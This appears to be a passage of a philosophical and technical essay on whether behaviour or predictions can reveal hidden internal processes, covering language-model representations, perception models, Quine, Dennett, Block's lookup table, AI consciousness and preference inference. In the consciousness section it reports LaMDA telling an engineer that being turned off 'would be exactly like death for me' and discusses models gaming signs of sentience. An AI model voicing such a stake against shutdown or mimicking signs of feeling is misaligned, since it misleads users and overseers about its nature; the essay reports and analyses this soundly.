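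The experiments are more persuasive than the approximation. They used 27 kinds of word pair that differ in one respect, such as male and female or English and French. In several families of language model, the direction from one word's representation to the other's closely matched the direction that a linear classifier used to tell the two words apart, and mostly did not match the directions for other concepts. The match held when the two measurements used separate words. These results support a linear code for these concepts, much as the belief-state experiments did for small artificial sources. The first assumption had less support. It requires the remaining uncertainty about c to be close to 0, but a rough measurement gave 0.75.

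Even a flawless version of the theorem would not determine what c is. Writers follow "New" with "York" partly because of the word they have just written, so c has to include such details for the first equation to hold. Setting c equal to the entire earlier text satisfies the equation but involves no mental concepts. The theorem connects a network to whatever latent variables one assumes, without identifying the ones in the writer's mind.

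The linear change is also a more serious problem than the reordering and rescaling of voices. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while f(x) typically has a few thousand entries. Unless the probabilities have a simpler structure, many different states of belief about c will produce the same f(x).

### Nearly equal predictions

No trained model predicts perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly perfect one has nearly the right representation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this for networks with the same kind of final layer. They start from the known result that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations f and f′ are varied enough, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. Each representation is then a linear transformation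 of the other.

They then proved that this no longer holds for networks that only nearly agree. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from using one network's probabilities when the other's are correct. In their construction, the inputs for each label form a cluster, and the second network has the same clusters in a different order. As the researchers lengthened the lists g(y) from 3 units to 18, both networks became nearly certain of the same labels, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of their representations stayed at about 0.001 or below, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match.

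This can happen because unlikely answers contribute little to the loss. Suppose two networks both give a picture a 99.98 per cent chance of being a cat. One gives "dog" 0.015 per cent and "ship" 0.005 per cent, and the other has these figures swapped. The divergence is only about 0.0001, even though the first network's outputs imply that a cat is more like a dog than a ship and the second's imply the opposite.

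Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained two image classifiers. One network represented trucks between cars and ships, and the other represented them between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their predictions differed substantially, with a divergence of 1.13. This pair therefore shows that networks with nearly equal test loss can have different representations, but it doesn't show that networks with nearly identical predictions can.

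The researchers also found a stricter measure that does give a guarantee. It measures how much the differences between two networks' log probabilities vary, so disagreements about unlikely answers count. If the networks are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in f(x). Since the dissimilarity can't usefully exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 1/8,000 for 4,000 entries. Their image classifiers had only two entries and still weren't close enough for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, so trained networks may be more similar than the theorem guarantees.

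This result is a problem for the argument that good prediction requires modelling causes. A falling loss is the usual evidence that a language model is improving, but it can't show on its own that the model is approaching any particular representation. Both theorems also compare only networks from one family, whose last step is to multiply two lists of numbers. A human writer's thinking may not end with that step, and outside the family even identical predictions would not imply matching representations.

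### Expectations, senses and costs

Psychologists also face a hidden-cause problem in Bayesian models of perception. These models describe an observer with three parts: a prior (what the observer expects before looking), a likelihood (how the senses respond to each stimulus) and a loss function (how bad each error would be). The observer combines the prior and likelihood, then chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss.

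People with different beliefs and values can behave identically. Two drivers see a shadow that might be a pedestrian. One thinks the chance is 1 per cent and that hitting someone would be 990 times as bad as braking for nothing. The other thinks the chance is 10 per cent and that it would be 90 times as bad. Multiplying the odds by how many times worse a collision would be gives 10 for both, since (1/99) × 990 = (1/9) × 90. Any further evidence multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the two drivers will always brake at the same moments.

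Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when the parts of such a model can be identified separately in tasks where people estimate a single quantity, such as the angle of a tilted bar. The senses turn the angle θ into a noisy signal m = F(θ) + δ, where the noise δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The loss is the size of the error raised to an unknown power p. J(θ) = (F′(θ)/σ)² measures how finely the senses distinguish angles near θ.

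One part is easy to recover. Where the senses are finer, people's answers to two neighbouring angles overlap less, so the overlap reveals J whatever the prior and the loss. If the loss is also known, the prior follows from people's systematic errors. For squared error (p = 2) and little noise,

bias(θ) = (1/J(θ)) × (log prior(θ))′ + (1/J(θ))′,

where the dash means the rate of change with θ. The first term pulls answers towards expected angles. With J and the bias both known, the equation gives the slope of the log prior at every angle, and hence the prior.

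If p is unknown and the noise is the same on every trial, the prior and the loss become confused in a precise way. An observer with exponent p₁ behaves like another with exponent p₂ whose prior is

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4).

Suppose F is twice as steep at vertical as at oblique angles, so J is four times as large at vertical. Someone who expects all angles equally and minimises squared error will give the same answers as someone who expects vertical bars twice as often as oblique ones and minimises the fourth power of the error. An experimenter who assumed the wrong loss would report an expectation the person doesn't have.

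Varying the noise, for example by showing the bar for different lengths of time, separates the two observers because their biases change by different amounts. Hahn and colleagues proved that two small noise levels are enough to determine J, the prior and p for almost all models, even if the sizes of the noise levels are unknown. In an existing experiment with exposures from 20 milliseconds to a second, 2,000 trials at one exposure barely distinguished one exponent from another. The same number of trials split between two very different exposures distinguished them much better. All 9,936 trials together favoured a nearly flat prior and a high exponent, around 8, over the squared error that psychologists usually assume.

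The exceptions have zero volume, so a model drawn at random would almost never be one of them. Yet they include a model that psychologists often use for judgements of time and size, in which the just-noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus (Weber's law) and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Testing people at more noise levels cannot separate this model's prior from its loss. The volume calculation also assumes that the prior and the senses are drawn independently, whereas evolution and experience may well tune the senses to what is common. Hahn and colleagues found that people's sensitivity to angles closely follows how often those angles occur in images of the world. For judgements of time, they suggest first getting people used to an unusual mix of intervals, which should change the prior. This worked in simulations, but they have not tried it on people.

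All of this assumes the person is a Bayesian observer of the stated kind. Someone might instead have learned by trial and error how far to adjust each answer, with no stored expectations and no weighing of costs. If the adjustments matched a Bayesian observer's at every noise level, the analysis would still return a prior and a loss function. Hahn and colleagues recommend checking whether the fitted model reproduces people's biases and the spread of their answers. A mismatch would rule the model out, but the learned adjustments would produce no mismatch.

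## The case that there is no single hidden process to recover

A person who has only learned how far to adjust each estimate of a bar's tilt might still behave in every situation as though vertical bars were more common. It is fair to ask whether expecting vertical bars involves anything more than this. If it doesn't, it is correct to attribute a prior to this person, even though doing so seems mistaken.

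### Two translation manuals for one language

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) makes a classic argument of this kind about meaning. He imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people agree. If they agree in just the situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", the linguist can treat the two as equivalent when people use them as whole sentences.

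The word *gavagai* might refer to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts of a rabbit that are still attached to it. Pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. Pointing at an ear, then at a foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that doesn't settle it either. The linguist also has to translate the local expression for "is the same as", and changing that translation can compensate for a change in the translation of *gavagai*.

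| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| *Gavagai* | rabbit | attached rabbit part |
| The expression for sameness | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |
| Answer for the ear and foot of one rabbit | Yes | Yes |
| Answer for the ears of two rabbits | No | No |

Quine thought that linguists could make compensating changes like this throughout a language. Two translation manuals could then fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. These dispositions cover what people would say in every possible situation, so neither more data nor interventions on what speakers see or hear would help the linguist choose between the manuals.

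Anderson's rival codes for mental images also gave the same responses, but he thought physiology might one day show which of them people have. Quine went further. In a passage included in the course handout *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he denies that the meanings of sentences are hidden from the translator and says "there is nothing to them, beyond what these fumbling procedures can come up with". One translation manual can be better than another because it makes conversation go more smoothly, but neither has to be the right one. The same applies between people who share a language. Someone could translate a neighbour's English into the foreign language with one manual and back with the other, and get a perverse reading that fits everything the neighbour says.

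The indeterminacy has limits. Sentences about what speakers can plainly see allow few rival translations, and a translator can identify some logical words from which sentences people accept and reject. For example, an expression is a negation if it turns any short sentence that people accept into one they reject, and vice versa.

Quine also deliberately excluded the inside of the speaker's head from the evidence, because he was interested in the usage that speakers learn from one another. Someone who thinks that meaning depends partly on the brain could treat the two manuals as another pair of observationally equivalent theories, accepting that both fit the behaviour but still expecting one to be right. Brain studies might show, for example, that speakers keep a mental record of each animal but not of its separate parts.

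### Beliefs as patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) applies a similar idea to beliefs. He first asks what makes any pattern real. His example is a picture of 900 dots in black and white bars, each ten dots wide, with some dots changed at random. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Writing "bars ten dots wide" and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern exists if there is a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has thought of that description.

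If 1 per cent of the dots are the wrong colour, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 73 bits. This rises to about 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent, the code takes the full 900 bits and no pattern is left.

Attributing beliefs and desires also compresses a great deal of detail. To predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, we only need to suppose that he sees the brick and doesn't want to be hit. Tracing the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves to his muscles would be hopeless. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He concludes from its success that it picks out a real pattern, and that this is enough to make beliefs real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are real enough for physicists to use even though they aren't extra lumps of matter inside objects.

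The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs had to be structures in the brain written in a kind of inner language. On his view, an observer of behaviour sees those structures through noise, just as someone looking at the dots sees perfect bars that a program has spoiled. Dennett replied by making a similar picture in nearly the opposite way. He started with black dots clustered loosely around five positions, with no sharp edges. A program then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced edges, although the program had never contained a perfect set of bars. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspected that language has a similar effect on thought, with distinct words making beliefs look more definite than the brain states behind them.

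The first process nearly always puts edges at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots, while the second more often puts them a dot to one side. Dennett accepted this, but he argued that it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both kinds of picture as bars. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the dots, but anyone who wants to know how the program works should look closely at the misplaced edges.

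### Rival accounts of one person

Dennett also thought that two people could attribute different beliefs to the same person, with no deeper fact to settle which of them was right. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Their theories mostly agree but sometimes make different predictions, from what she will order for dinner to whether she will take her own life.

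Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 predictions about Ella. Both are right on 85 and both are wrong on five. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right on five of those, so each is right 90 per cent of the time. Both attribute their misses to noise. If nothing about their successes and failures shows either of them how to improve, Dennett sees no basis for saying that one has found Ella's real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this made the disagreement sound too trivial, because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions.

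A learner interested only in prediction would not have to choose between Brown's and Jones's theories. When the theories agree, it could give their prediction a probability of 94 per cent, and when they disagree, it could give each prediction 50 per cent. If every question has two possible answers, its average loss would be 0.38 bits, compared with 0.47 for someone who relied on one theory. It would predict Ella better than Brown or Jones would, without deciding which of them was right about her beliefs.

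Dennett accepted that looking closely enough at Ella just before she acts would favour one of the two predictions. But this would mean replacing the intentional stance with a more detailed description of how she works. His claim is therefore about beliefs, so there may still be a fact about what her brain is doing.

If he is right, output-only data could in principle reveal more about beliefs than about algorithms. A learner that knew what people would do in every situation would know everything about what they believe. Any actual record covers only some situations, though, so the learner would have to infer the rest.

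### Different mechanisms for the same ability

A more modest version of this view accepts that a definite process produces every answer, but denies that everyone must use the same one. Philosophers call an ability multiply realisable if different mechanisms can produce it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do, and that psychologists then discover their minds work very differently from ours.

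In Block's example, one system might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical structure explicit. The second system needs simpler rules of inference but has the extra work of translating. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were not intelligent because their design differed from ours.

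People may produce the same outputs through different internal processes. Quine, in a passage Dennett quotes, compares people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. One person can also use different methods on different occasions, as when a child remembers some sums and counts out others. In that case there is no single process by which people add, or even by which this child adds, although the child did each sum in a particular way.

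Because of multiple realisability, there may be no single algorithm behind a population's answers. A learner could still try to recover the function that people compute, or find out which algorithms they use and how often. The child's response times, for example, might show which sums the child solved by counting.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argued against the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. His counterexample is a machine that picks its replies from a very long list. He did not conclude from the Martians that internal processes are irrelevant.

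Suppose programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine finds all the conversations in the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth.

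The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Block's main objection, though, was that the machine does only the most elementary processing, so he thought a machine whose list came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. He admitted that he could not say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires.

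Ned Block used the term "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. The view only has to rule out some kinds of processing, so it is compatible with intelligent Martians whose minds work differently from ours.

The machine is a problem for anyone who thinks that having beliefs consists only in fitting a predictive pattern. Attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the machine would help predict its replies and would take far less space than the list, so the pattern is real by the standard of *Real Patterns*. They would have to say either that the machine shares her beliefs or that having beliefs also depends on what goes on inside it.

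### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

Block also describes a smaller design, which stores only one reply to each thing the questioner might say at each point. The number of stored replies then depends only on the questioner's possible remarks, but it still grows exponentially. After n remarks, the machine needs a stored reply for each of 10¹⁵ⁿ possible histories.

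| Remarks by the questioner | Replies stored for the latest remark | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 5 | 10⁷⁵ | |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms |
| 50 (an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Even if every atom in the universe stored one reply, a table covering six remarks would be too large. Block mentions ways to save space, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or copying the inattention of real people, who get bored and misread things. These don't save enough, because even if the questioner had only 1,000 possible remarks each time, the table would need more replies than there are atoms in the universe by the 27th remark. Block accepted that such tricks only delay the point at which the table becomes too large, though he hoped they might delay it long enough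 to simulate ordinary conversation.

His main reply was that physical impossibility doesn't matter. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent, including a machine that could exist only in a universe with different physics. This is a good reply to that definition of intelligence, but it has less force against someone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence in the actual universe, where no system that converses freely for an hour can be using a complete table. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is about one bit for every 60 possible first remarks, so the model must compute most of its replies rather than look them up.

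Behaviour and a limit on size can therefore rule out a complete lookup table, but they can't show which of the remaining processes is at work. Dennett suggested to Block that the behavioural definition should require a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this was a condition on internal processing, and that anyone who adopted it had therefore already accepted psychologism.

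He also described machines that might meet the new condition. One tracks every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers will type. Another contains a complete theory of your psychology and deduces what you would say. Neither needs a larger store for a longer conversation. Block thought these machines were arguably unintelligent too, but he admitted that he hadn't fully made the case. Either way, they would give your answers by methods that differ from yours and from each other's. So the size of the table shows that a compact system has to compute its replies, but the system's behaviour still doesn't establish how it thinks.

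### What follows for consciousness

Whether the process matters also affects how we should treat AI systems. As *The state of AI consciousness research* explains, most ethical views hold that we can wrong a being only if it can have experiences, especially good or bad ones. Unless behaviour is enough for consciousness, matching human outputs would not settle whether a system has experiences.

According to computational functionalism, a state is conscious because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, Aunt Bertha's lookup table would not feel pain, even if it complained exactly as she would, because nothing inside it plays the role that pain plays in her. Other views tie experience to biology, and on some of these a computer running the same algorithm as a brain might still feel nothing.

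The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raise a further problem in a 2023 essay on YFile, a York University news site. Scientists judge whether animals feel pain by looking for markers, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valued to avoid a severe enough harm. But a language model has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of feelings. When Google's model LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me", it gave the sort of reply that people find convincing. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

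A sign is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely when the feeling is present than when it is absent. If 80 per cent of animals that feel pain nurse their wounds but only 10 per cent of other animals do, seeing an animal nurse a wound multiplies the odds that it feels pain by 8. If training on human text makes a model equally likely to say that it is afraid whether or not it feels anything, the statement leaves the odds unchanged, however closely the model imitates human writing.

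The statement would not lower the odds either. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later essay by Birch, agrees with him that bad reasons for thinking chatbots are conscious don't settle whether chatbots are conscious.

The gaming problem applies to behavior as well as words. Andrews and Birch describe a robot for training doctors that detects pressure and produces a pained expression copied from people. Birch later worked on a study that adapted a hermit crab experiment for language models. In the original, researchers gave the crabs electric shocks to see how strong a shock would make them leave their shells. The new study did not rely on models' reports of their own states, but people often write about giving things up to avoid pain, so a model could have learned that pattern from text as well. Birch told Scientific American that there was no comprehensive test for sentience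 in AI.

Andrews and Birch recommend looking for features of a system's internal organisation that it could not have copied from human behaviour. To learn which features matter, they would compare animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as vertebrates, octopuses and crabs. But if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain showed the same signs of pain as the animal, they would take those signs seriously. They don't think the fact that the emulation runs on silicon would be enough reason to dismiss the signs.

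### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept the gaming problem as a point about evidence and still deny that learning by imitation rules out feeling. On this view, if learning to predict human text gave a system states that play the role of fear, those states would be fear, however the system acquired them.

But predicting fear may not require such states. A model could, like Yudkowsky's actress, represent a character's fear to predict the character's next words without sharing that fear. Block imagines an extreme case in which a robot is controlled by a tiny person who understands only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When asked to name a favourite philosopher, the robot answers "Heraclitus" because the person has deduced that you would make that sound, without understanding the question or the answer. Block says the robot is not intelligent because its states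 don't cause one another in the way yours do.

A functionalist could agree with that diagnosis. The test for a language model would then be whether its representation of fear changes the model's own priorities and actions, or only its predictions of what a frightened character would write. Functionalists would also have to say how closely the roles must match. If they want to allow for conscious Martians with different algorithms, they can't require strong equivalence with humans.

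*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) offers another defense of the imitator, based on consistency. We judge whether other people are conscious by observing and interacting with them. If no observation or interaction could distinguish a machine from a person, then empirical grounds alone cannot justify refusing to treat the machine as equally likely to be conscious.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that we have no reason to think an animal in apparent pain learned to behave that way by copying creatures in pain, whereas a language model did learn from such creatures. The paper therefore recommends looking at the computations behind the behaviour. This seems a fair reply for existing models, because researchers can investigate their training and internal organisation, and both differ from ours. The argument for the perfect imitator would apply only to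 a machine that no such investigation could distinguish from a person.

Experts still disagree widely about AI consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. He lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among those who think AI systems are already conscious, and Block among those who think conscious AI is a distant prospect at best. A mistake could lead people to deny rights to beings that deserve them, or to sacrifice human interests for machines that feel nothing. Schwitzgebel expects society will have to choose how to treat AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

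## Whether simplicity can choose among processes that fit equally well

When several processes fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Researchers who think outputs can reveal the workings of the mind hope that this preference, or some other inductive bias, will lead a learner to the process people use. Sceptics reply that the simplest process may not be the human one. For example, a learner who prefers simplicity and sees a record from one of Moore's push-button lamps will choose the lamp with two states, even if the lamp with four produced the record.

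Theorists often measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million repetitions of "10" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because the program has to list them. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert any program from one language to another. That constant matters little for the complexity of a very long record, but it can reverse a comparison between two explanations of similar length.

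### What people want and how well they pursue it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether simplicity can separate a person's goals from their skill at reaching them. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation for how much the person values it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. The pair (p, R) fits the person when p(R) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation.

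They assume the learner already knows π completely, so it can predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to observe. Even then, every reward function fits, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces π.

Suppose an office worker takes fruit at lunch when the cakes are behind the counter, but cake when they are on display. At least five accounts of how the worker chooses fit this behavior.

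| Account | What she wants | How she plans | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | To eat healthily | Well, unless she can see cake | Hide the cakes |
| Perfectly rational | Whatever she takes in each situation | Always gets what she wants | Change nothing |
| Perfectly perverse | Whatever she leaves in each situation | Always gets what she doesn't want | Swap her choices |
| Rule-follower | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
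| Weak-willed, reversed | To eat unhealthily | Works against herself, unless she can see cake | Display the cakes |

The rational account assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The perverse account negates those rewards, and its planner picks the action with the lowest. The reversed account replaces the weak-willed account's R with −R and its p with a planner that treats every reward as its negative, so the two changes cancel.

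Most people would choose the weak-willed account. A helper that chose wrongly could do a lot of harm, and no compromise is safe for a helper with no idea which reward function is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such a helper does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### The length of each account

Simplicity does not single out the weak-willed account either. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the worker's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. An account of her, made up of a planner and a reward function, becomes such a program if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no account that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because the account and the instruction together would then be shorter than the shortest program.

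The rational account comes close to this minimum. It needs the behaviour program, plus instructions to score whatever that program does as 1 and everything else as 0, then pick the highest score. If these instructions take 200 bits, the account takes 1,000,200 bits, only 300 more than the minimum. The perverse account needs two more minus signs, and the rule-follower needs little beyond the behaviour program. The reversed account is about as long as the weak-willed one, since changing two signs turns one into the other.

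Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account we would call correct is longer than the rational, perverse and rule-following ones. Any account that fits determines the behaviour, so its length is roughly that of the behaviour program plus the information needed to pick out that account once the behaviour is known. They think the correct account needs a lot of this extra information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, and views on that vary between cultures, within them, and sometimes from one moment to the next.

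If singling out the correct account took 1,000 bits, that account would be 800 bits longer than the rational one. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so it would favour the rational account by 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1. Observing more behaviour could not change those odds, because both accounts predict all behaviour equally well.

This half of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a formal definition of a reasonable account would probably solve the problem, so they can't use one to prove that reasonable accounts are long. But the other half already shows that the correct account can't be much shorter than its rivals.

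Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the rule-follower takes about as long to run as the behaviour program. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the rule-follower has the simplest possible reward function and the rational account has a very simple planner. Even if the two parts had to be equally complex, a mixture that treats her as a rule-follower in some situations and as rational in others could qualify.

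One could reply that the behaviour program may itself contain goals. The shortest program that produces all of a chess player's moves might well score positions and search ahead for high scores. The rule-follower account would contain that whole program, so a researcher could find the scores in it, even though the account officially gives the player no goals. But this reply works only if the shortest program resembles the player's own process, which is the point in dispute.

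### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e to the power of its value. If someone picks an apple over a pear 73 per cent of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or e to 1, so the apple is worth one unit more. Adding the same amount to both values would leave these odds unchanged, but that ambiguity is harmless. A noisily perverse person, who tends to choose what they value less, would make the same choices if they valued the pear more, so the direction of the preference comes entirely from the assumption.

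Under an assumption like this, researchers can recover a good deal. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing which ambiguities remain if people plan perfectly. Observing someone in enough different environments then removes all of them except an added constant and a change of scale. If researchers don't know how the person plans, observing them in more environments may not help.

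Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption for the office worker. A learner that used it would treat her first few cakes as slips, but after a hundred it would infer that she prefers cake whenever it is on display. Some researchers have therefore built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and inferred their strength along with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more flexible approach, in which the planner starts out noisily rational and adapts to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Another option is to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. One could pay the worker for points in a game, see how she plans, and assume that she plans the same way at lunch, though her lunches alone could not confirm this.

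Evidence about the process could help us choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one of his 990 possible hands would beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but the steps in her reasoning would show which was true if the observer knew what each step meant to her. In practice we could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would still be relying on many prior assumptions to interpret her.

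People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Human text is full of such judgements, and a language model can learn to predict them. Using them as evidence of what people want requires a further assumption, that people are usually right about each other's goals and mistakes. This doesn't follow from the text or from a preference for simplicity, though it is a modest assumption that most of us would accept.

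### Identifying a language and speaking it

Researchers on language learning have disagreed about simplicity for longer. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learners who hear only correct sentences. He treated a language as just a set of sentences. The learner hears them one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right guess, even if it never knows that the guess is right.

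Gold proved that no learner can learn every language in a family that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose language 1 contains only "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, while the infinite language contains every string of ha's. A teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, as it eventually must if it can learn that language. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses language 2, and continues like this forever. The teacher eventually presents each sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

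Cognitive scientists have used the theorem to support the view that children are born with some knowledge specific to language (Johnson, 2004). But a learner can speak a language without identifying it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves that for any finite or endless list of infinite languages, there is an algorithm that eventually produces only new, correct sentences of whichever listed language its examples come from.

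*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives a simple case in which a learner can generate a language without being able to identify it. One language contains all the whole numbers, positive and negative, and each of the others leaves out exactly one. However many numbers a learner has heard, it can't tell whether one is missing or just hasn't come up yet. But a learner that lists the whole numbers in order (0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on) makes at most one mistake and covers the entire language without identifying it. Generation can be harder under stricter requirements. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that the strongest form of "generation with breadth" is as hard as identification.

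### Predicting speech without finding the grammar

Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, gave simplicity a larger role. They assume that a computable process, helped by random coin tosses, produces everything the learner hears. Their ideal learner considers every program that could have produced the input so far. A program l bits long gets a weight of 2^(−l), the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each bit, and the learner predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. The total weight of an input x is

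λ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(y)),

where the sum runs over all programs y whose output begins with x. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is λ(x0)/λ(x).

Let μ be the probabilities that the true process gives to each text, and K the length of the shortest program for μ. That program is among those the learner considers, so λ(x) is at least 2^(−K) × μ(x) for every text x. The learner's total log loss can therefore exceed that of someone who knows the true process by at most K bits, however long the text. From this follows a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. If the learner's error is the difference between its probability for the next symbol and the true one, the expected squares of these errors, added up over an endless text, come to at most

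(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K.

If the true process takes a million bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 350,000. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the learner can expect errors of 0.1 or more on at most about 35 million symbols, even in a text of trillions.

This doesn't contradict Gold, because the learner only has to predict well, and the text comes from a random process instead of a teacher who can choose a misleading order. The absence of a sentence then counts as evidence. Suppose that in the infinite laughing language each extra "ha" is half as likely as the one before, so one sentence in eight has more than three. The chance of hearing 100 independent sentences without one that long is about 1 in 630,000, so a learner who hears none can be fairly confident that the language stops at three. Chater and Vitányi make the same point about a child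 who hears "went" many times and never hears "goed".

The learner comes to predict accurately. It also becomes increasingly accurate at judging which sentences are grammatical and at continuing a conversation much as other speakers would. Chater and Vitányi state that it does not output a theory of the language's structure, and that their theorem concerns its predictions, not how it represents the language.

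The weights show why more text would not reveal the speaker's grammar. Suppose two grammars give every text the same probability, but one takes 1,000 bits to write down and the other 1,010. The learner favours the shorter grammar by about 1,000 to 1 before it hears anything. A billion sentences would not change those odds, because every sentence supports both grammars equally. If the speaker uses the longer grammar, the learner will always favour the wrong one and still predict the speaker almost perfectly. Which grammar is shorter might also depend on the programming language used to write them down.

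Chater and Vitányi count this indifference as an advantage, because the result holds whichever theory of grammar is right. They accept that the indifference may unsettle psychologists, who want to know how the mind represents things. In *Identification of probabilities*, they report that data are often enough to learn the underlying model if one assumes it is computable. But what they identify is a probability distribution, and two different grammars can produce the same distribution.

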